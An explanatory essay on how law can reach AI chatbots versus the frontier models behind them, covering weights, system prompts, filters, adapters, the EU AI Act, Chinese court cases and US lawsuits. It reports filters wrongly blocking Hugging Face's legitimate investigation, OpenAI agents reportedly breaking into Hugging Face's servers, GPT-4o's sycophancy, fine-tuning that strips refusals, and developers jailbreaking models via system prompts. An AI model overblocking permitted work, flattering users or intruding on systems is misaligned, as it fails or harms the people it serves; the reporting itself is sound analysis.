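# Regulating an AI product and regulating the frontier model behind it: what copyright and other law can reach

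## How a chatbot is built from a model

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. It has two parts, a product and a model. The product is what the user interacts with, including a screen to type into, an account, and a set of filters and tools. The model produces the reply, and consists of a very large collection of numbers and the plan for calculating with them. Governments can regulate either part. For example, they might require the product to check users' ages or tell them they are talking to a machine, or require safety tests on the model before anyone uses it.

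A company can close a chatbot and keep the model, or give the model away and let strangers build chatbots that the company never hears about. The distinction between chatbot and model matters most with frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability of their time. Anyone with a working copy of one can use its abilities without the product its maker built around it.

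### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A model's abilities come from training rather than from code written line by line. The company that trains the model, called the developer, starts with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another along connections of differing strength. These strengths are called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs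 hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

After its initial training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further in a way that changes the existing weights or adds to them. They may train it on examples of good answers, or reward the answers that people prefer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes training the models first on a mix of public web text, other datasets and text from other models, then in a long second stage to turn them into assistants with the values Anthropic wants. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Because those refusals are stored in the weights, somebody else with access to the weights can remove them through further training.

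Training a model is very expensive, but the resulting weights are a file that can be copied to a disk, and the file is not always huge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes two models that the company released for anyone to download in August 2025, one with 117 billion weights and the other with 21 billion. At about four bits per weight, the larger takes up roughly 60 gigabytes, the size of a big video game. *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), from Hugging Face, whose website is a main exchange for such files, adds that the larger model fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and that the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

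### Hosting and the API

A model can't answer anything until someone loads its weights onto computers. The developer of a hosted model loads them onto machines it controls and receives requests over a network. Some requests come from the developer's own chatbot. Others come through the API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests and get answers back. A shop's customer-service chatbot may be little more than a web page, a page of instructions and a connection to another company's API. The shop is then the deployer, the party that puts a product built on the model to use, and it never holds the weights. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes without handing over the weights.

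An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Newspapers often call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, with examples, several steps from complete secrecy to complete openness: a model that outsiders cannot use at all, a model inside one application, a model behind an API, an API that also allows fine-tuning, and downloadable weights with more or less of the accompanying material. The big change comes when the weights can be downloaded, because until then every use of the model passes through the developer's machines.

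### The path of a message

Suppose someone uses the Claude app to ask how to test whether their company's website is easy to break into. The main steps in what happens next are well known, though companies differ in the details and publish only some of them.

The app's servers first check whether the account exists, what it has paid for, whether it has used up its allowance, and whether the company has barred it. A company can bar an account for dangerous use. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* described how Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and had banned and reported their accounts. Anthropic could do this because the requests ran through its own system.

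Next, the product puts hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with one, which supplies recent information and encourages certain behaviour, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models and leaves others unpublished. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison asked Claude about a passage missing from the published text. Claude described a core prompt followed by extra blocks for memory, web search, file creation and other features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

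A filter then examines the request. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems used only to detect particular kinds of misuse. A question about breaking into websites could easily cause a false alarm, since a security tester and a criminal would word it the same way. If the filter lets the question through, the model receives one long text made up of the hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, any web pages or files the product has fetched, and the question.

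Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into numbers. These pass through the layers of the network, where the weights determine how they combine, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The weights ordinarily stay the same throughout, however many conversations the model handles.

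A second filter may check the reply and block it before the user sees it. Otherwise the user receives the reply, and the company may keep a record. Anthropic requires all traffic for its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests.

Only the calculation uses the main model's weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the weights and the network's architecture as the model and most of the rest as the surrounding system, with trained filters as a borderline case. The developer can change the surrounding system without retraining the model, and sometimes does so to repair a fault in the model. Before the June 2026 launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse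 than its predecessors. It dealt with most of these problems by rewriting the claude.ai chatbot's system prompt, and left correcting the model itself to the training of later models. Updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, so a company that builds its own chatbot on the same model has to write its own instructions, and does not benefit from the repair unless it copies the new wording.

### One model in several products, several models in one product

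Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different names and customers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the general public with extra filters. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. It released Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. It also planned a version for selected biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones. Including that version, a law that counted products would find three where a law that counted models would find one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)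 reported in September that the public and restricted tiers continued with the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The website-testing question could therefore be sent to Fable 5 and answered by Opus 4.8, in the same window and under the same product name. ChatGPT has routinely done something similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that sends each message to one of several models according to how hard the message looks, which tools it needs and what the user has asked for. Once a user reaches the usage limit, smaller models take over. Programmers using the API could call the slower "thinking" model directly. OpenAI kept the routing in its next version, as Willison pointed out in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*. A test of "ChatGPT" may thus test several models, in proportions that the tester cannot see.

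### Four things a law might reach

A law aimed at a chatbot, or at the abilities behind it, has four possible targets.

1. The product: the company that offers it controls it and can switch it off for all its users, whether or not that company made the model.
2. The hosted model: its developer controls it and can switch it off, and every product that depends on it then stops working or has to change models.
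3. Copied weights in other hands, whether the developer released them, somebody leaked them or a thief took them: each holder controls a separate copy, and nobody can switch off all of them.
4. A student model, which another developer has trained on the first model's answers (the technique is called distillation): that other developer controls it, and the first one has no means of switching it off.

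A company that hosts its own model can cut off access to it. After launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both, apologised to customers, and later restored it. If the weights had been on public download sites, the suspension would have changed little for people who already had them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that want the safeguards of OpenAI's own products may have to rebuild them. OpenAI does not offer these models through its API, so it has no user accounts to ban and no record of what users asked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time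 but cannot take them back, and that a correction reaches only those users who choose to install it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, so hostility to openness is unlikely to explain this view.

Although nobody can switch off every copy of a model, its use can still be limited. Download sites can delete a model, which puts off casual users, though determined ones can find a copy elsewhere. The largest models also need a great deal of hardware and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. If a copy needs rented chips, a law could bind the company that rents them out, but there is no such company to regulate when a copy runs on someone's own laptop.

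Stolen weights would pose the same difficulty, and probably a worse one, since the most capable models are mostly closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. It expressed less confidence that data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

Some people want their own copy of a model because nobody else controls it. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their filters wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation, CBS News reported.

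A student model, which is trained on another model's answers, has its own weights, so there is no copied file to trace or delete. Its developer may host those weights or publish them, and if published they spread like any other open weights. The original model's developer can refuse further requests, which is the purpose of Anthropic's filter against copying, but it cannot take back answers already given.

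An order to shut down a chatbot therefore need not affect the model behind it, and an order to shut down a hosted model leaves existing copies and student models running. The reach of any particular law depends on which of the four it applies to and on whether it can require a changed filter, a suspension or the deletion of a file, or only a payment after the damage is done.

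## Where the model ends and the product begins

A legal duty that falls on "the model" needs a definition of the model, and few good ones exist. To look for definitions, Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers published since 2012, kept 37, and read more than 80 laws, standards and policy documents by hand. Counting repeats, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". Laws usually use "system" for the product a user interacts with. Many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system, or covered only one special kind of model.

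### How the OECD's definitions changed

Most official definitions come from documents of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not binding. The OECD borrowed from a standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. There, a model is a machine's picture of its surroundings. A household robot with such a model could work out that food is spoiling inside a closed fridge, but another part of the robot would decide what to do about it. The OECD's 2019 definition kept this meaning, describing a model as an "actionable representation" of the environment and using a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns inputs into outputs.

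In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram of an AI system and replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model", though the accompanying text still defined a model as a representation. By 2024 the OECD also had to account for systems that learn by trial and error which action to take, without representing their surroundings, so it broadened the term to include them. Its 2024 memorandum describes a model variously as a core component that makes inferences, a representation, a function from inputs to outputs, and a rule for choosing actions. In a self-driving car, "model" would have meant the map in 2019, but by 2024 it could also mean the part that decides how to drive.

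Today's language models fit the later meaning better. After pre-training, a network is arguably a model of the text it learned from. Fine-tuning makes it a less accurate model of that text, for example by making its output more polite than typical internet writing, but nobody thinks it is less of a model as a result. The loose wording did little harm in a document without legal force, and the OECD stated that its definition of an AI system did not address liability. The European Union then used closely related wording in a law that gives model providers and system providers different duties.

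### The wording of the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* lists adaptiveness as a requirement, but the word "may" makes it optional. If adaptiveness were required, an ordinary chatbot, whose weights stay the same in use, might fall outside the definition.

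Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, so it covers both hosted and downloadable models. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

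Article 3(63) relies on the term "AI model", but the Act never defines it. The closest it comes is Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, which describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own" because they need further components, such as a user interface. As A&O Shearman point out, this leaves narrow models without rules of their own. A model that only reads X-rays comes under the Act through the system a company builds around it. It also seems to follow that open weights are not a system until somebody adds an interface, and that person may have had no part in training the model.

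### A test for what belongs to the model

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture. Parameters are the weights and any similar numbers learned in training, and architecture here means the complete plan for calculating with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

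One test for whether an item is part of a model began with three conditions drawn from the OECD's 2024 text. The item should be a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters should change during training, and they should usually stay fixed afterwards. Under the shortened test, an item is part of the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

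In the shop's customer-service chatbot, which runs on another company's model, the weights pass both parts of the test. The customer's question fails because it is material for the system to process, not a component. The activations, the intermediate numbers that the network calculates on the way to a reply, also fail because they do not persist after the calculation. The shop's system prompt might tell the chatbot to be polite and never to promise a refund. That could affect every answer, but the prompt belongs to the system because it is text and contains no trained parameters. The shop may also keep a database of its returns policies, which software searches for passages to give the model. The database belongs to the system because it holds data, and so does the temperature, which is only a setting. The shop could change the prompt, the database and the temperature in an afternoon without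 changing the weights.

Architecture fails the test because engineers design it and training does not alter it. Sun and colleagues include it anyway, because weights are useless without a plan for calculating with them. They also include training data in the scope of the model because it shaped the weights, although it is not a component of the finished system. Both additions are reasonable, but neither follows from the two questions. Treating weights and architecture as a pair has some legal precedent. According to a machine-written summary, OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026), a Beijing court found that a company had competed unfairly by using the "structure and parameters" of another company's image model.

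### Filters and adapters

A filter that blocks a list of banned words has no trained parameters and plainly belongs to the system. A filter trained on thousands of dangerous and harmless requests is harder to place because it has trained parameters. Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about such filters. They count them as part of the model "in some cases" in their item-by-item assessment, but treat filters as parts of the system when they discuss EU law.

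Under their rule for composite models, trained parts make up one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot produce it separately. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its sections for each piece of text, is one model by this rule. The rule suggests that a trained filter is better described as a second, smaller model inside the same system, because it can score a request for danger without the main model. The main model's developer may still have to provide the filter, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models counts filtering among the measures a model provider can take against serious risks. A duty on the model's provider can thus lead to a change in the system.

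Adapters are small sets of trained numbers that alter how an existing model behaves. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a correction to add to them. If one layer's weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million, LoRA could train two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to get a full-sized grid of corrections. The two thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original.

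An adapter clearly meets Sun and colleagues' test for being part of the model, because it is a component made of trained parameters and does nothing without the base model. But the adapter and the base may have different makers. For example, one company may train the base, a customer may train the adapter, and a third party may run the two together. Anyone who keeps the adapter in a separate file can also remove it to recover the original model. A website that offered one base model with 1,000 adapters would seem, under this definition, to offer 1,001 models.

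Chinese courts have already dealt with adapters. Mondaq's *AI“犯错”，谁之过？* describes a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, in which a platform offered base image models and let users train LoRA adapters. Some users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, and others could then generate new pictures of him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform could not fully control the output and had no automatic duty to check every upload in advance. It still held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement, partly because the platform served end users directly and profited from what they generated. The court ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan, and the appeal court upheld the judgment. Another machine-written summary, OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), reports that in another LoRA dispute, over characters from the series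 *Battle Through the Heavens*, a Shanghai court held the user liable and not the model company. In the Ultraman case, at least, the court based its decision on what the platform did and earned, so it did not need to decide whether an adapter is part of a model.

### AlienChat and Clearview AI

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app, launched in 2023, that connected users to a foreign large language model. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). A sample of 12,495 chats from 150 paying users contained 3,618 that the authorities classed as obscene. In September 2025, a Shanghai district court convicted two people behind the app of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

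The defendants argued that the language model could already write about sex and that their app merely exposed this ability. Their lawyers added that the defendants had changed the system prompt to make the characters more lifelike. The court found instead that the defendants had written prompts to get past the model's ethical limits. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026), the court described the output as highly controllable and predictable, and held that the developers had substantive control over it.

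Sun and colleagues think their definitions lead to the same result, since a system prompt is outside the model and nobody had modified the model itself. This slightly overstates what the definitions can do, because a prompt can only draw out what the weights can produce, so every obscene reply depended on both the prompt and the weights. The definitions identify the part the developers changed, but the court also needed a reason to blame them for changing it, which it found in their control over the output. The foreign model's developer was not on trial, so the verdict does not establish that a model developer in that position is blameless. The court even described writing the prompt as "training" the app, although a prompt changes no weights.

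*国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the appeal court upheld the sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. The trial court had thought private chats lacked the circulation typical of dissemination. Press accounts of the appeal verdict gave no reasons for the change.

Another Chinese court reasoned about control in much the same way. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, sentenced six people to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months over a service that generated more than 370,000 still images, many of them obscene. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built after breaking the underlying model's safety limits.

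When regulators objected to Clearview AI's face recognition system, the American company replied that the model within it, a recognition algorithm, was neutral technology separate from the database. Clearview had built the database by collecting photographs of faces from public websites and turning each into a faceprint, a list of numbers that software can compare with a new photograph. By 2024 the database held over 50 billion images. A 2022 settlement with the ACLU, a civil liberties group, in effect accepted the separation. The settlement barred Clearview from giving database access to most private entities in the United States, and to any entity in Illinois for five years, but let the company sell the algorithm without the database. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the faceprints as biometric data still tied to identifiable people, and Clearview could no longer operate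 there.

Clearview was right, under Sun and colleagues' definitions, that the recognition network is a model and the stored faceprints are not. But the company had also trained its technology on scraped photographs, and Sun and colleagues group training data with the model rather than the product. A complaint about scraping therefore applies to both the network and the faceprint database. The remedies differ because a company can delete a person's entry from a database, but the network's weights contain no such entry. Italy's data-protection authority faced the same difficulty when it restricted ChatGPT in 2023.

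### Agents and routed products

An agent is a product in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Sun and colleagues classify agents as systems, because they combine models with tools, memory and ways of planning. They leave open whether every tool belongs to the system. If an agent books a flight on an airline's website, it would be odd to call the website part of the AI system.

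An agent's abilities are harder to assign to the model or the product. Without tools, a model asked to find a software flaw can only read the code and suggest where the flaw might be. If it can run the code, it can test a suggestion and try another if that fails, so the same weights may succeed at a job they would otherwise have failed. Sun and colleagues avoid defining a model by the tasks it can do, because success may come from the combination of parts. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, however, defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks. A tester who examines the model without tools may underestimate what people can do with it, but one who adds every available tool is partly testing the tools. For a law about dangerous abilities, it probably makes sense to test the model with tools that its users could easily attach, and to hold the deployer responsible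 for the tools it connects.

A product that routes requests among models is easier to classify, at least at first. ChatGPT has sent easy and hard questions to different models, and programmers could call one of those models directly. That model therefore works on its own, unlike a section of a mixture-of-experts network, and the product is one system containing several models. A trained router is probably another model.

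The number of models behind a product depends on design choices that users cannot see. A company could train a router and three networks together so that none was useful alone, and the same chat window would then run on one model. If the law required a safety report for each model, the company would file one report instead of the three or four it might otherwise have filed. A duty on the product avoids the need to count models, because the company is responsible for the reply whichever model produced it. But that duty would not cover the same models when other companies use them.

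### Drawing the line by control

These cases support the objection that the line between model and product is too unstable to base legal duties on. A chatbot may refuse to discuss bomb-making because of its weights, its system prompt or a separate filter, and the developer can move that safeguard from one to another between versions. Company labels don't show where the line is either. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and "system cards" from GPT-4 onwards, Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters in the product.

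The line also does not settle when a modified model becomes a new one. A little cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while a much larger update may change its behaviour less. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, have proposed separating insubstantial changes, such as system prompts, from substantial ones, such as jailbreaking (getting round a model's restrictions). These categories can overlap, since AlienChat's developers used a system prompt to jailbreak a model. Sun and colleagues fairly reply that nobody can judge how much a model has changed without first knowing what the model is, but they do not claim to say how much change is enough. They accept that their boundary could look arbitrary and that lawmakers should revise or abandon it if it stops matching real differences in control.

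Their main answer to the objection also relies on control. They argue that a legal definition is useful when it picks out a separate part of the technology that a particular company or person controls. Companies can then divide the work by contract, as long as someone identifiable is responsible for each duty. The shop is responsible for its system prompt and the model's developer for the weights, even if they disagree about how to classify the filter.

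China's Supreme People's Court took a similar approach in September 2026, in guidance to judges on disputes about AI. According to the text in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, courts should consider how open and closed models, and general and specialised ones, differ in risk and capacity for control when dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users. In copyright disputes, judges must also consider each party's role, the precautions it took and what it earned, according to the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026). Under the guidance, product liability covers only AI in physical form, such as a robot, so a chatbot is not a product for that purpose.

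Control is not always clear-cut either. The Ultraman platform had only partial control over its users' adapters, and the court also considered its profits. Timing makes control harder to assess, especially with open weights. Before release, the developer alone decides what the model can do and whether anyone else gets it, but afterwards each person who downloads the weights controls a copy. A court that considers only who controlled the model when the harm happened will identify the downloader but overlook the developer, who could have kept the weights private.

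## Laws that act on the product, and where they stop

A company that offers a chatbot to the public is usually easy to find, and a court or regulator can order it to add an age check, change a warning, pay compensation or close the service. Most of the law applied to chatbots so far works this way. Some of it is specific to AI, but many of the lawsuits rely on consumer, product-safety and privacy laws written for other purposes. These laws can change a product a great deal, but they have much less effect on the underlying model if other companies also use it or people already have copies on their own machines.

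### The EU AI Act's duties on systems

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5 bans some practices, including manipulating people into serious harm and indiscriminately scraping images of faces to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview AI built its collection. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of those systems must assess risks, check their data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Providers of ordinary chatbots have a lighter duty under Article 50, which is to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

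In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin, and it postponed those duties to 2027 and 2028. It also gave older systems a few extra months to start marking AI-generated content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that this extension does not cover the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

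| Duty on AI systems | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original eight bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a machine; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Two further bans | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI inside products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

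The two further bans concern AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

When a system breaks the rules, a national authority can require its provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act defines a recall to include disabling a system's use. A company that breaks one of the bans also risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

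Suppose a firm sells a recruitment tool that ranks CVs by sending them to another company's hosted model. Once the high-risk duties apply, the firm will have to meet them as the tool's provider, even if the model's developer never had recruitment in mind. An authority that finds the tool unsafe or discriminatory can have it withdrawn. The model will remain available to its other users, perhaps including a rival recruitment tool with a similar prompt, which the authority would have to investigate separately.

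The amendment may make it easier to examine the product and the model together. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, among the amendment's eight main changes. The Commission had proposed putting the office in charge of systems built on a general-purpose model when one company provides both. One regulator could then examine ChatGPT and the models behind it, though the duties for each would remain separate.

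The limits of these duties are clearer with open-weight models. The Act exempts much open-source AI, but not from the bans, the high-risk duties or Article 50. A company that built a "nudify" website on a freely downloadable image model would therefore break the new ban. An authority could close the site, but it could not withdraw the model from people who had already downloaded it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who runs the model for personal, non-professional use. Criminal law may still punish that person for making or sharing nudified images, but the police would have to find offenders one at a time.

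### Suing over a chatbot's design

Liability law usually applies after somebody has been hurt. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented or imitated characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of whether the law on defective products covers a chatbot. That law can make a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness, but American courts have generally not treated the ideas in a book or film as a product.

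In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained, among other things, that the app did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

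Conway's distinction is close to the one between product and model, but not identical. An age check is clearly part of the app. The words of a reply come from the model and look more like expression. But a character's habit of professing love to a teenager could come from its prompt, from fine-tuning or from both, and someone at the company chose each of those. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury had to resolve this. By then, Character Technologies had barred under-18s from open-ended chats, which it could do without changing the model's weights.

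Other defendants still dispute that a chatbot is a product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reported that OpenAI made this argument to a federal court in October, in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does count software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets injured people claim compensation, but not have a model changed or withdrawn. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

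American plaintiffs often ask for changes as well as money. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Jacob Lee Irwin, a Wisconsin resident, alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic, and asks the court to order reasonable safeguards. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, other plaintiffs who sued in California in November 2025 asked more specifically for ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and to alert an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could probably do both with a classifier and some ordinary code around the model.

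Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, is harder to fix from outside the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Within days, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap and then restored the previous version of the model. It attributed the problem to training that had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Even if a court ordered OpenAI only to make its product, ChatGPT, less sycophantic, the company might have to retrain or replace the model to comply fully.

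California's legislature dealt with similar harms by statute. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service. An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referrals to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, the operator must provide a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

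Under SB 243, the operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to people in California. A company that only supplies the underlying model has no duties under the law. If a teenager downloads an open-weight model and talks to it on a home computer, there may be no operator to sue or to suggest a break after three hours.

### The state attorneys general

The attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can sue on behalf of the public without waiting for an injured person to come forward. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in early 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) called the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

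The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) treats ChatGPT as one product with the language models as components, and its ten counts mix alleged faults in different parts of that product. Several of these concern the app. Florida alleges that OpenAI offers it without adequate age checks or parental consent, builds in features that encourage compulsive use, and collects data from children under 13. The complaint also describes a memory feature, on by default, that uses earlier conversations to make the chatbot seem personally close to the user.

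The defective design count mostly concerns what the chatbot writes. Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. The alternatives Florida suggests are vague. It says OpenAI could have left out the harmful features, done the safety testing its own scientists recommended, and kept the research teams it dissolved. Florida does not specify whether OpenAI should have retrained a model, rewritten a prompt or added a filter.

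This vagueness may not matter to OpenAI's liability, since OpenAI made all the parts. It would matter if another company had supplied the model, and it matters for the remedy. Florida asks for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and several permanent orders. These would require OpenAI to stop collecting young children's data without a parent's consent, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, and stop the unlawful practices described in the complaint. None of the orders mentions a model. But one of the listed practices is offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing", so a judge who granted the whole request could end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models.

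Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that in September the state requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. Florida also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from encouraging users to prolong their conversations. OpenAI could keep Florida's minors out by checking ages and locations, but it couldn't limit a halt in model development to one state. Florida's consumer law provides for injunctions that take effect "throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubted that an order would bind OpenAI elsewhere. OpenAI had just voluntarily paused training of its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

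Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), the lawyers Taylor, Friedman and Matelis describe the allegation the suits share, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Here too, the design includes both the app and the model. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accused OpenAI of manipulative design tactics and of embedding "a trained tendency toward agreement". Training puts such a tendency into the weights, so this is one of the few allegations that clearly concern the model.

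According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, some of the states want OpenAI to delete personal information that it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. OpenAI could delete that information from its account records and stored conversations. If it had also trained a model on those conversations, the model would remain unless the order covered the model too.

Press accounts do not quite agree on how many of the eight states want limits on model development. CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, a Reuters report, says the states in general are asking to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* names only Arkansas as seeking limits on self-improving models and advanced testing. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and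 six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* also names Arkansas, but as an example of "some states", so there may be others.

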